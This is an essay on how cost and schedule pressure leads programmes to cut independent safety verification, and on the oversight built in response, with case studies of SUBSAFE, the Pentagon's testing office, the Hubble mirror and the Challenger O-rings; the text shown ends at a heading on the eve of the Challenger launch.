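# Why safety testing is cut under cost and schedule pressure, and the oversight designed to prevent it

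## What independent verification is and why it gets cut

Independent verification is the checking of a critical system by people who did not build it and do not answer to those who did. Navies, space agencies and aircraft regulators have relied on it for decades, and governments and AI companies now argue over how much of it advanced AI systems need. Managers of large engineering programmes have long cut it when money or time runs short, by cancelling tests, shrinking them or overruling the reviewers who asked for them. Some of the faults missed as a result have killed people. Since the 1960s, inquiries into such losses have proposed a series of oversight arrangements to prevent these cuts. Most of the evidence on whether the arrangements work comes from what happened to each one afterwards.

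### The terms

Verification means checking, by test, analysis or inspection, that a system meets its safety requirements. Engineers usually pair it with validation, which checks that the system does the job its users need. A system built correctly to the wrong requirements would pass verification but fail validation. The usual reference is standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In IEEE (2005), verification provides evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, and validation provides evidence that it solves the right problem. That edition dealt with software, and the current one, IEEE (2024), also covers hardware and whole systems.

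The difference matters because a system can pass every check against a bad requirement. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace all such accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an egregious case, in which the requirements did not deal with the fault of a single sensor. Their claim is a useful warning against expecting too much of tests, but a poor argument for dropping them, because the aircraft industry built that record while doing slow, expensive checks. The record does not show what would happen if manufacturers stopped.

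IEEE counts verification as independent when it has technical, managerial and financial independence from the development organisation, meaning that the checkers' methods, managers and funding all come from outside it.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where they can, use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they should test it too, because a fault in the tool can hide the same fault in the product. The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror went into orbit with an error hidden in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby saw a similar problem in the AI safety frameworks of 2024, the published rules on which dangers a developer tests for and how it responds. The frameworks they examined relied on adjusting the AI model itself, with no separate component to guard against its failures.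 Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Managerial independence means the checkers work for an organisation outside both the development team and the programme's management. They choose what to examine, how and in what order, and they send their findings to developers and management at the same time, without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence means an outside organisation also controls their budget, so nobody in the programme can divert it.

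An office can easily have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, gives the example of the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme office funded part of its checking.

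IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each independence they keep:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation, side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
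| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE gives the modified form its highest grade for financial independence because the checkers have their own budget, but the National Academies committee objected that checkers and developers in this form take both direction and funding from the same organisation. The word "embedded" can mislead, because an outside evaluator with a desk in the developer's offices is closer to the integrated form.

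The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further checkers are from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings take to reach anyone who can use them. This delay is a legitimate reason to keep checkers close, apart from any wish to control them. The Air Force also reported that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that a capable team's presence alone gave developers a reason to be careful.

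A waiver is a formal decision to proceed although the system does not meet a requirement. At NASA, requests for software waivers go to a technical authority, a body outside the programme's chain of command that owns the technical requirements and decides on exemptions. Waivers are not in themselves a sign of trouble, since a big programme will always have some requirement that turns out to be unnecessary or impossible, and a written waiver at least puts a name and a reason on file. The difficulty is deciding which reasons are acceptable. NASA's *Waiver Process*, a set of slides on the agency's rules, reserves permanent exceptions for requirements that do not apply to a project at all, and rules them out for requirements that are merely too hard, too expensive or too slow to meet. The slides' definition of an ordinary waiver has no such exclusion.

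Even when independent verification is required, a project can obtain a waiver. NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, requires independent software verification for every human spaceflight project, every project with a life-cycle cost above a billion dollars, and some smaller projects that carry important payloads. A project that meets these criteria but receives none of the agency's central funding for this work must either pay for it or obtain a waiver. If the project pays, the money comes from the budget of the team under examination, which financial independence was meant to avoid.

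Schedule pressure means the penalties managers and staff face for missing a date, whatever the state of the product. A manager may be penalized as much for a delay caused by finding a crack as for one caused by slow work.

### Why testing gives way before other work

The most important tests often need a finished product, and by the time one exists, earlier delays have used up the spare time in the schedule. Suppose a two-year programme reserves its last three months for tests, and the 21 months of work before them run 10% over. If the delivery date stays fixed, testing loses 2.1 of its three months. IEEE recommends running verification alongside development, partly to avoid late surprises. Reviews of designs and code can be done that way, but a trial of the complete system has to wait until the system is built.

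Independent verification also takes money from this year's budget and time from the schedule, and both are certain and easy to see. The benefit, when there is one, is an accident that does not happen, which nobody can point to at a budget meeting. The National Academies committee argued that a programme with critical deadlines, many late changes and serious consequences for error should widen its checks regardless of cost. It then conceded that deadlines and tight budgets "can pressure management into reducing, rather than enhancing" them. Such cuts weaken the checks when there are more mistakes to catch, because people make more mistakes in a hurry.

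Another reason tests get cut is that the manager who approves one bears the whole delay. If the manager cancels the test and the system fails, the loss spreads over the crew, the public, customers, insurers and quite possibly the manager's successor.

### A worked example

Take a test that costs 10 million dollars, delay included. There is a 2% chance that the system has a fatal fault, the test would find such a fault 80% of the time, and an undetected fault leads to a loss of 1,000 million. The value of the test to everyone together is

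0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 million = 16 million dollars,

which is 6 million more than it costs. Now suppose that the programme bears only a fifth of the loss. To the programme the test is worth a fifth of 16 million, or 3.2 million, and it skips the test. Nobody has misjudged the risk or behaved recklessly by the programme's own accounts.

With these figures, the programme would have to bear 62.5% of the loss (10 divided by 16) before it would choose to buy the test on its own. Courts can raise its share by awarding damages, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, and a manager with a launch date will usually bear only a small part of what the company pays. For everyone combined, the test is worth its cost once the chance of a fault exceeds 1.25%, but for the programme it is worth buying only above 6.25%. If the chance is between those two figures, the programme will turn down the test even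 though its total benefit exceeds its cost.

In a real programme nobody knows that the chance is 2%, which makes matters worse. Late in a programme, the people who settle the estimate tend to have a deadline to meet. If somebody argues the estimate down to 1%, the test is worth only 8 million, even counting its value to everyone, and cancelling it looks like a responsible use of public money.

Experience does little to correct them. If ten programmes each skip a test of this kind, and their risks are independent, the chance that all ten escape harm is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Had all ten run the test, each would have kept a 0.4% chance of an undetected fault, and the chance that all ten escaped harm would have been about 96%. Ten successes are likely either way, so they are very weak evidence that the test was unnecessary. A loss becomes more likely than not only once 35 programmes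 have skipped the test. Running the test doesn't persuade many people of its value either, since it finds nothing 98.4% of the time, and each time that happens it looks like 10 million dollars wasted. This encourages what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the standard because no harm has yet followed.

This crude example leaves out the repairs and further delay that follow when a test finds a problem. Most of these fall on the programme, which makes skipping the test even more attractive. The example also understates the test's value because it omits a benefit the Air Force reported, that developers take more care when they expect a competent check.

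### What strong rewards do to attention

The programme, treated so far as a single decision-maker, is made up of managers and engineers who divide limited attention among many tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed how rewards affect that division. They consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and a worker who finds it harder to attend to the other tasks when giving more attention to one. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks then draw effort away from the rest.

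One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily tell whether the builder finishes on time but can hardly measure care and attention to detail. They suppose that a job done without care is worthless. Even a small bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed fee with no bonus. This works because they also assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the client asks. They use the result to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward timely completion, while such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and monitor quality.

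A launch date is easy to measure, but a safety margin is very hard to measure until it runs out. Rewarding a programme's managers for meeting dates can therefore draw their effort away from safety, if speed and safety compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow that when two tasks support each other, a reward for one can help the other. Some checking does save time. For example, a design review that catches an error in the first month spares everyone the rework. Speed and safety compete most over the long test at the end.

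One solution is to offer only weak rewards for meeting the date, though few customers would accept that. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two more. An employer can use rules instead of rewards, restricting what people may do where it is hard to judge how well they do it. An employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks and strong rewards to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another whose pay depends less on results. They acknowledge that tasks cannot always be separated so neatly, and that their model greatly simplifies how organisations group tasks into jobs.

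### Four families of remedy

The proposals that followed the major accidents fall into four families, and many real arrangements combine them.

Separate authority, the institutional form of the split job, moves the decision from the programme to people who do not bear the cost of delay. For example, under NASA's *SWE-223*, the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance has the final say on any proposal to relax the requirement for independent verification. In the worked example, an official who counted all the costs and losses would compare 16 million with 10 million and order the test. But an official who does not bear the cost of delay may also order tests that are worth less than they cost, and programme managers complain about this for both good and bad reasons.

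A mandated test is one that law or contract requires before production, launch or release. The decision whether to test is made years ahead, when no deadline is close. The drawback is rigidity, because whoever writes the rule has to foresee which test will matter. Any power to waive the rule returns the decision to when pressure is greatest.

Outside inspectors, from a regulator or a hired firm, supply findings that the programme did not write. The value of those findings depends largely on who chooses the inspectors, who pays them and what they are allowed to see. An inspector who relies on the developer for the next contract is also under pressure to keep the programme on schedule.

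Protected disclosure is a report of danger or wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation. Engineers inside a programme often know that a test has been cut, and why. Speaking up can end their careers, while nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. The programme itself faces the same imbalance on a larger scale. Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, but it does not give the person who receives the report any power to stop a launch.

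## Submarines and weapons: separate authority and tests required by law, 1963 to 2026

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive off New England on 10 April 1963. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. The Navy never established the exact cause, but it came to suspect that a pipe joint had failed. Its inspectors had already found many poor joints on the submarine.

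Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique. Sullivan (2003), who headed the Navy's ship design directorate at the time of his testimony, told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that they worked "on a not-to-delay vessel basis", meaning the checks could continue only if they did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard. If the rest were as bad, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 poor joints. Allowing for sampling error, and assuming the inspectors had picked typical joints, the number could have been between about 280 and 620, but even 280 was a good reason to check the others.

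In the Navy's best reconstruction, at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Spray shorted the electrical systems, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

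### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months of the sinking and issued the certification rules that December. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or bring it back to the surface if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not cover whether the submarine can do its military job. Because the list of parts is short, it is practical to treat every requirement as compulsory.

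Each piece of work on those parts requires a signed record, such as a weld form, a pressure test result, or proof of which metal was used. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and keeps them for the life of the submarine. The submarine cannot be certified without them, however well the work was done. A manager who cancels a required test therefore saves no time, because the submarine cannot leave port while the record is missing.

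Certification comes in two stages, one before sea trials and one after. First, the builder and the government supervisors assigned to it formally state that the work complies. The programme manager collects the documents against a checklist, the technical authority and the safety office review them, and auditors examine a sample of the records and of the installed equipment. A senior officer then certifies the boat for sea trials. After the trials, the boat must pass a second review before it may operate without restriction.

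The controls continue once a submarine is in service. Anyone who opens a certified system must record and sign for the work of restoring it. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals. This practice began in 1969, when the Navy considered running USS Queenfish for an extra year before her overhaul. Lloyd (2006), NASA's deputy chief of safety, called the inspection results "surprisingly poor" in a set of slides titled *SUBSAFE*, and the Navy made such inspections routine. Auditors visit the organisations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards, the fleet and Navy headquarters.

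At headquarters the Navy divides authority among three parties. The programme manager runs the work and answers for cost and schedule, the technical authority decides on waivers, and the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office audits everyone's compliance. All three must attend when the programme manager presents the certification package, and any of them can stop the process until the others have resolved the problem. The programme manager therefore has to persuade two parties whose jobs do not depend on the schedule.

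This veto is strong but not fully independent, because all three parties belong to the same headquarters organisation. SUBSAFE would therefore not meet the strictest form of independence in the IEEE standard. For a new submarine, the final signature comes from the executive officer in charge of submarine programmes, who is also responsible for delivering the boats. Sullivan said that any party can halt certification, and also that the ship design directorate makes the final decision on technical requirements.

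### How much of the safety record SUBSAFE explains

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested causes that the programme would not have addressed. No certified submarine had sunk by the programme's fiftieth anniversary, according to Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired its oversight committee.

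The usual before-and-after comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Lloyd lists the 16 losses by year, and 13 of them came before the end of the Second World War, many in small, primitive boats. From 1946 to 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, USS Cochino, USS Stickleback and Thresher, or one every six years, which is half the rate it usually quotes. Even at that rate, it would have lost six or seven in the 40 years to 2003. If such losses happen at random, the chance of seeing one or none is about 1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement.

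But SUBSAFE may not account for the whole drop in losses. It was not designed to prevent the kinds of accident that sank Cochino (a battery fire and explosion) and Stickleback (a collision with a surface ship). If only Thresher counts, the earlier rate falls to one loss in 18 years. At that rate, one would expect about 2.2 losses in the next 40 years, and the chance of none is about 11%, or 6% over 50 years. This favours SUBSAFE but is not conclusive. A rate based on one accident is unreliable, especially when the period ends with that accident because it prompted the reform. The Navy also changed submarine design and operating procedures after 1963, and the loss record cannot show how much of the drop came from those changes rather than from SUBSAFE's audits and signatures.

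The audit findings are better evidence. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE, and in September 1985 it made the safety and quality office an independent organisation, so the independent office cannot explain the clean record of the previous two decades. Auditors and a group of senior reviewers found that past success had encouraged complacency and that people had begun to see the standards as goals rather than requirements. This normalization of deviance had developed over about 20 years in a programme that the Navy had built to enforce its standards. The Navy caught it without losing a boat, which is probably the best argument for recurring audits.

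Staff cuts can weaken an oversight office even if it keeps all its formal powers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which took SUBSAFE as a model for NASA, described the program as sparing with waivers and "relatively immune to budget pressures". Two months later, Sullivan told Congress that compulsory staff cuts were continuing and that he was worried about having enough engineers to oversee submarine work.

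### The falsified steel tests

Another weakness of documentary proof is that the documents can be false. The Bradken foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, and shipbuilders used its castings in hulls. For about three decades its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, altered the results of strength and toughness tests that the steel had failed. She did so for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy, and the parts were intended for 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

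Schedule pressure does not seem to have been her main motive. Many of the tests measured toughness at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. HeraldNet, citing the criminal complaint, reported that when an investigator confronted her, she said she might have altered results because she thought this was "a stupid requirement". The sentencing judge called it a crime of pride. In effect, she waived a requirement she had no authority to waive, and left no record that anyone else could challenge.

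A metallurgist preparing to succeed Thomas uncovered the fraud in 2017 after noticing altered test cards. Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers knew before then. According to the Department of Justice, the company told the Navy what it had found but then suggested that fraud had not caused the discrepancies, and it later admitted that these misleading statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. Thomas went to prison for 30 months and Bradken paid $10.9 million. By early 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts. The Department of Energy (2022) also told its sites to look for Bradken components.

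An auditor who checks only that every casting has a signed test result can't tell a false result from a true one. Repeating some of the tests would have worked much better. If half the castings had false results, a second laboratory retesting ten at random would have had about a one in a thousand chance of missing the fraud. This assumes that a casting that failed in Tacoma would fail again elsewhere, but even a less reliable retest would probably have exposed the fraud decades earlier. In the terms of the IEEE standard, the Navy had managerial independence at headquarters but too little technical independence at the foundry, where one person controlled both the test and the report.

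### Tests that Congress requires

The Navy runs SUBSAFE itself, but Congress decided that it could not leave oversight of weapons testing in general to the armed services, which were both developing the weapons and judging the tests. In 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the vote resulted from scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, which failed in tests. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York only after the Army had started buying it.

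The president nominates the Director and the Senate confirms the nominee. The Director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to any of the services. The office oversees operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. This testing is closer to validation than to verification, because a missile can meet every engineering specification on a test range and still be useless to a tired soldier in the rain.

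The office also oversees live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions at a vehicle, ship or aircraft to see whether it and its crew would survive. The legal requirement for these tests came out of a dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working in the Pentagon, wanted to shoot at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. The Army resisted, preferring more limited tests. Congress then passed a law requiring realistic live-fire tests before a major system of this kind enters full production.

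The Director's power to block a programme is narrower than that of a SUBSAFE official, who can keep a submarine from sailing by objecting. A major programme cannot begin operational tests until the Director approves its test plan, so the Director can hold out for a better one. The Pentagon then cannot approve full-rate production until the programme has finished the tests and Congress has the Director's report on them. But even if the Director reports that a weapon does not work, the Pentagon can still buy it. The lawmakers were relying on embarrassment and their own control of the money to discourage such purchases.

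Programmes can get round even this limited rule. The live-fire law allows the defence secretary to waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. NASA's rules, by contrast, exclude cost as a ground for a permanent exception. A programme can also buy in quantity while it is still officially in low-rate production, the early stage that the law permits before testing ends. Lockheed Martin delivered hundreds of F-35 fighters before the aircraft completed its operational tests. By then, a bad result could lead to expensive repairs but was very unlikely to lead anyone to abandon the aircraft.

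The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition," a newer fast track for getting new weapons to troops, avoids the statute and falls outside the office's formal mandate. In 2024 Congress gave the office 10.6 million dollars to oversee more of these projects, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the services would use the fast track to avoid required tests.

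### The 2025 order to cut the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave managers seven days to issue dismissal notices and end all contractor support. It also placed the office's senior civilian leaders on leave. Hegseth justified the changes by saying that an internal review had found redundant functions not required by law, that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

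The size of the cut depends on the starting point. It is about three-quarters when measured from the usual figure of 126 authorised civilian positions, but Military Times (2025) reported that 82 civilians were working there. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a breakdown that adds up to 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. On any of these counts, the office was cut far more deeply than the rest of the department, which eliminated about 10% of its civilian positions in 2025, according to *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce* (Noury, 2026).

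The partial recovery was uneven. Cyber testing went from 10 positions to 5 and back to 9, while land warfare, which would cover a new Bradley or Sergeant York, went from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the 92 programmes removed had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cut does not explain the whole drop. The number of programmes per civilian position, a crude measure of workload, rose from 3.0 to 5.8 just after the cut, then fell to 3.8. The measure excludes the contractors, whose analysis the office had relied on.

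Hegseth later made a more serious case for the general approach. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a November 2025 speech about buying weapons faster. Delay is harmful in war, since soldiers must fight with the old weapon while they wait for a better one. But the argument applies poorly to this office, because operational tests are how the Pentagon finds out whether a new weapon will fail in combat. With fewer tests, troops may get the weapon sooner, but they will have to find more of its faults themselves.

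Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had taken on too many programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and the abrupt end of a support contract had disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputies, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals in disputes with the services. GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts, but a year is too short to expect one, and an office with fewer people is also less likely to notice one.

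The order did not change the office's legal duties. Congress had made the Director independent in 1983, but this did not stop a defence secretary from removing most of the Director's staff. Lawmakers have since tried to fix this weakness. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work, and Congress separately called for a report within 60 days on the effects of the reorganisation. The Pentagon had not delivered that report by May 2026. In their letter of 12 August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked who had calculated the 300 million dollars in savings, and how.

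They also asked why the office's annual reports had disappeared from its public website. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of them, including some that had been public for years, and reading them now requires a Defense Department access card. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that adversaries could use artificial intelligence to piece together American weapons' weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, although anyone who wanted the older reports has had years to copy them. Congress can still receive the findings. But the Director cannot stop a bad weapon from entering production, and public embarrassment was one of the few ways to make the Pentagon reconsider.

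## The Hubble mirror and the Challenger launch, 1977 to 1990

The Navy did not leave the certification of its submarines entirely to the programme manager, but on NASA's largest projects of the 1970s and 1980s, safety and quality staff often reported to the managers whose work they were checking. The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in April 1990 with a misshapen main mirror because nobody had independently tested its shape. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had advised against the launch the evening before, and managers had overruled them. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama ran both the telescope project and the Shuttle's booster rockets.

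### How the mirror came out wrong

Hubble's main mirror is a glass disc 2.4 metres across. Opticians at the contractor, Perkin-Elmer in Connecticut, shaped it by polishing a little, measuring, and polishing again. Measuring was the harder part. A mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to check, because light sent out from the centre of the sphere comes straight back to it. Hubble's mirror needed a slightly different curve, so its reflection would look distorted in this test even if the mirror were perfect.

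Opticians deal with this by placing a null corrector, a set of lenses or small mirrors, between the light source and the mirror. It bends the light so that a mirror with the correct curve looks like a sphere. The optician then sees straight light and dark stripes, and any error in the mirror bends them. If the corrector is wrong, the optician will polish the mirror to the wrong shape and still see straight stripes.

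Perkin-Elmer designed a new null corrector for Hubble, with two small mirrors and a lens. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to this device. The lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from one of the mirrors, while the design allowed an error of a hundredth of a millimetre.

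The paperwork had disappeared, so the board had to reconstruct what happened. Technicians set the distance with a metal rod of known length, bouncing a beam of light off its polished end. To keep the beam centred, they fitted a cap with a small hole over the end of the rod. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away beside the hole, and the beam apparently bounced off this bare patch instead of the rod. When the technicians tried to move the lens to match, the adjusting screws couldn't move it far enough, so they inserted spacers. The board repeated the procedure with the original equipment and found the mistake easy to make, even probable.

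Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror to fit the faulty template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which was better than the contract required. But the mirror's true error was about 0.4 of a wavelength. It was too flat towards the edge, so light from different parts of the mirror focused at different distances. NASA had specified that 70% of a star's light should fall within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds. In orbit, that light spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds, or 49 times the area.

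### The tests that showed the fault

Perkin-Elmer's staff had seen signs of the error several times. To line up the equipment, they used an inverse null corrector, a device that imitated the reflection of a perfect mirror. The interference stripes should have been straight, but they curved every time, and no adjustment straightened them. The staff decided that the parts of the inverse corrector were badly spaced.

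They also had an older kind of null corrector, made only of lenses, which they had used for the early shaping. In May 1981 they used it to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, and it too showed the distortion. They dismissed the result because they considered the device less precise than the new one.

Both correctors were accurate enough to detect the error in the mirror. NASA's board found the lens-only corrector accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse corrector to 0.14. The error was 20 times the first figure and about three times the second. For both warnings to be false, two separately built instruments would have needed faults that produced the same kind of distortion.

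Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the new corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified". The board found no definition of these terms and no record that anyone had certified the new corrector. Nobody measured its spacing again after assembly. Perkin-Elmer had won the contract partly because its design allowed this measurement at any time, but the version for Hubble needed a longer measuring rod, which did not fit into the assembled device.

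NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror. Kodak tested it with two null correctors of a different design, and the board had every reason to believe its shape was correct. A comparison with either Kodak's mirror or its instruments could have exposed the error at Perkin-Elmer, but the two companies were rivals and exchanged little technical information, and NASA did not ask for one. *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, Rodney's companion report on quality assurance, included the findings of outside optical consultants, who concluded that even a cross-check between Perkin-Elmer's own null correctors would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore".

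An end-to-end test, in which engineers check the whole telescope by sending light through it, would have cost about as much as the telescope's optical assembly if done at full accuracy. It would have needed a flat mirror as large as Hubble's own, and probably a still larger mirror to test the flat one. A far rougher test would have caught an error as large as Hubble's, but managers believed that only a fully accurate test would be meaningful. Given that belief, they were right not to pay for one. Engineers did shine light through a small part of the assembled telescope to find its focus, but they didn't use the results to check the mirror's shape.

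### What cost, schedule and a closed team contributed

Budget pressure does not explain all of this. Perkin-Elmer stated in its proposal that it would rely on one instrument, and NASA accepted that before the crisis of 1981 and early 1982, when the estimated cost of the company's contract had risen several-fold, the schedule had slipped badly, and the programme faced possible cancellation.

The crisis mattered more when people had a chance to correct that decision. Late in the project, an advisory group warned of the risk of a gross error and suggested simple tests to look for one, but managers did not seriously consider the suggestion. NASA's board attributed this mainly to a complete lack of concern that such an error could happen, and only secondarily to cost and schedule. Cost had a more direct effect after the polishing was finished, when managers abandoned the final review of the test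 data to save money and reassigned the team. That review would have been a natural time to ask why three instruments disagreed.

The team's isolation probably did the most harm. Perkin-Elmer left the mirror to its Optical Operations Division, which assembled the null corrector in a room with a coded lock that only the division's measurement engineers could enter. Quality staff from NASA and Perkin-Elmer did not know that the division was building the device until it was in place above the mirror. Perkin-Elmer's engineering managers had kept quality staff out of key areas with the agreement of Marshall's project office. The company's quality staff reported to the telescope's project manager, which may be why the board found no written protest. A secret military project at the same site at first limited visits by NASA staff, but NASA negotiated unlimited access, so secrecy does not excuse the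 lack of oversight.

The conflicting results deeply worried some members of the division. They raised the matter with the head of measurement and the division manager, but it went no further. Perkin-Elmer employed optical scientists who could have interpreted the results at once, including the designers of the null correctors, but these scientists did not monitor how the division used their instruments.

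More inspectors would not necessarily have helped. The quality staff were not optical experts, and most of the test procedures did not specify what a good result looked like. Rodney found that, under the reporting rules, formal defect reports covered the mirror's glass and coating but none of the special equipment that measured its shape. A report on the curved stripes would have forced both Perkin-Elmer and NASA to look at them.

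### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

The engineers who worried about the Shuttle's boosters had no such trouble being heard. Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. A pair of rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected pressure at ignition to close the joint more tightly. In a 1977 test, the metal parts instead bent away from each other and loosened the rings.

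Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at Marshall did. One of them, Leon Ray, drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and the second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission traced this history in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, and its investigators found no reply to Miller. In 1980 a committee reviewing the Shuttle before its first flight recommended full-scale tests of the joint. NASA answered that the tests it had done or planned were enough.

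By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the programme needed a waiver, which headquarters signed in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection. Many managers still believed that the second ring would nearly always work, and NASA's problem reports still listed the joint as having a backup five weeks after the accident.

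Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the second flight, in November 1981. The damage became more frequent in 1984, partly because of a safety check. Before each launch, technicians blew air between the two rings in each joint to check that they sealed. They raised the test pressure because heat-resistant putty in the joint could hide a leak at low pressure. But the higher pressure also made holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes directed jets of hot gas at the ring. At the booster's nozzle joints, where the test pressure was raised in two stages, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. The field joints, which connect the booster's segments, had damage on one flight in nine before the increase. The Rogers Commission put the share afterward at more than half, although its list of flights shows damage on six of the 15 between the increase and Challenger.

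Thiokol and Marshall responded by working out how much damage they could accept. They calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and in laboratory tests a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. They treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin. In April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of the first ring in a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum. That ring had never sealed, and the gas also damaged the second. Diane Vaughan later developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this history.

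Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded to the nozzle damage with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had resolved the problem or explained why it was safe to continue. He then waived it for each of the next six flights, and again for Challenger's final flight. Mulloy explained that the constraint obliged his team to review the latest evidence before each flight, a reasonable requirement. But he both imposed and waived the constraint himself, whereas SUBSAFE required a technical authority separate from the programme manager to approve a waiver. The Rogers Commission found that the Shuttle programme's senior managers knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

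Meanwhile NASA was flying the Shuttle more often, with four launches in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. Challenger's last flight was the second Shuttle launch of January 1986. This pace left managers less time to learn from each flight before the next. On the flight just before Challenger's, gas had again damaged an O-ring, and NASA had not yet entered the damage in its problem-tracking system when Challenger launched.

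### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

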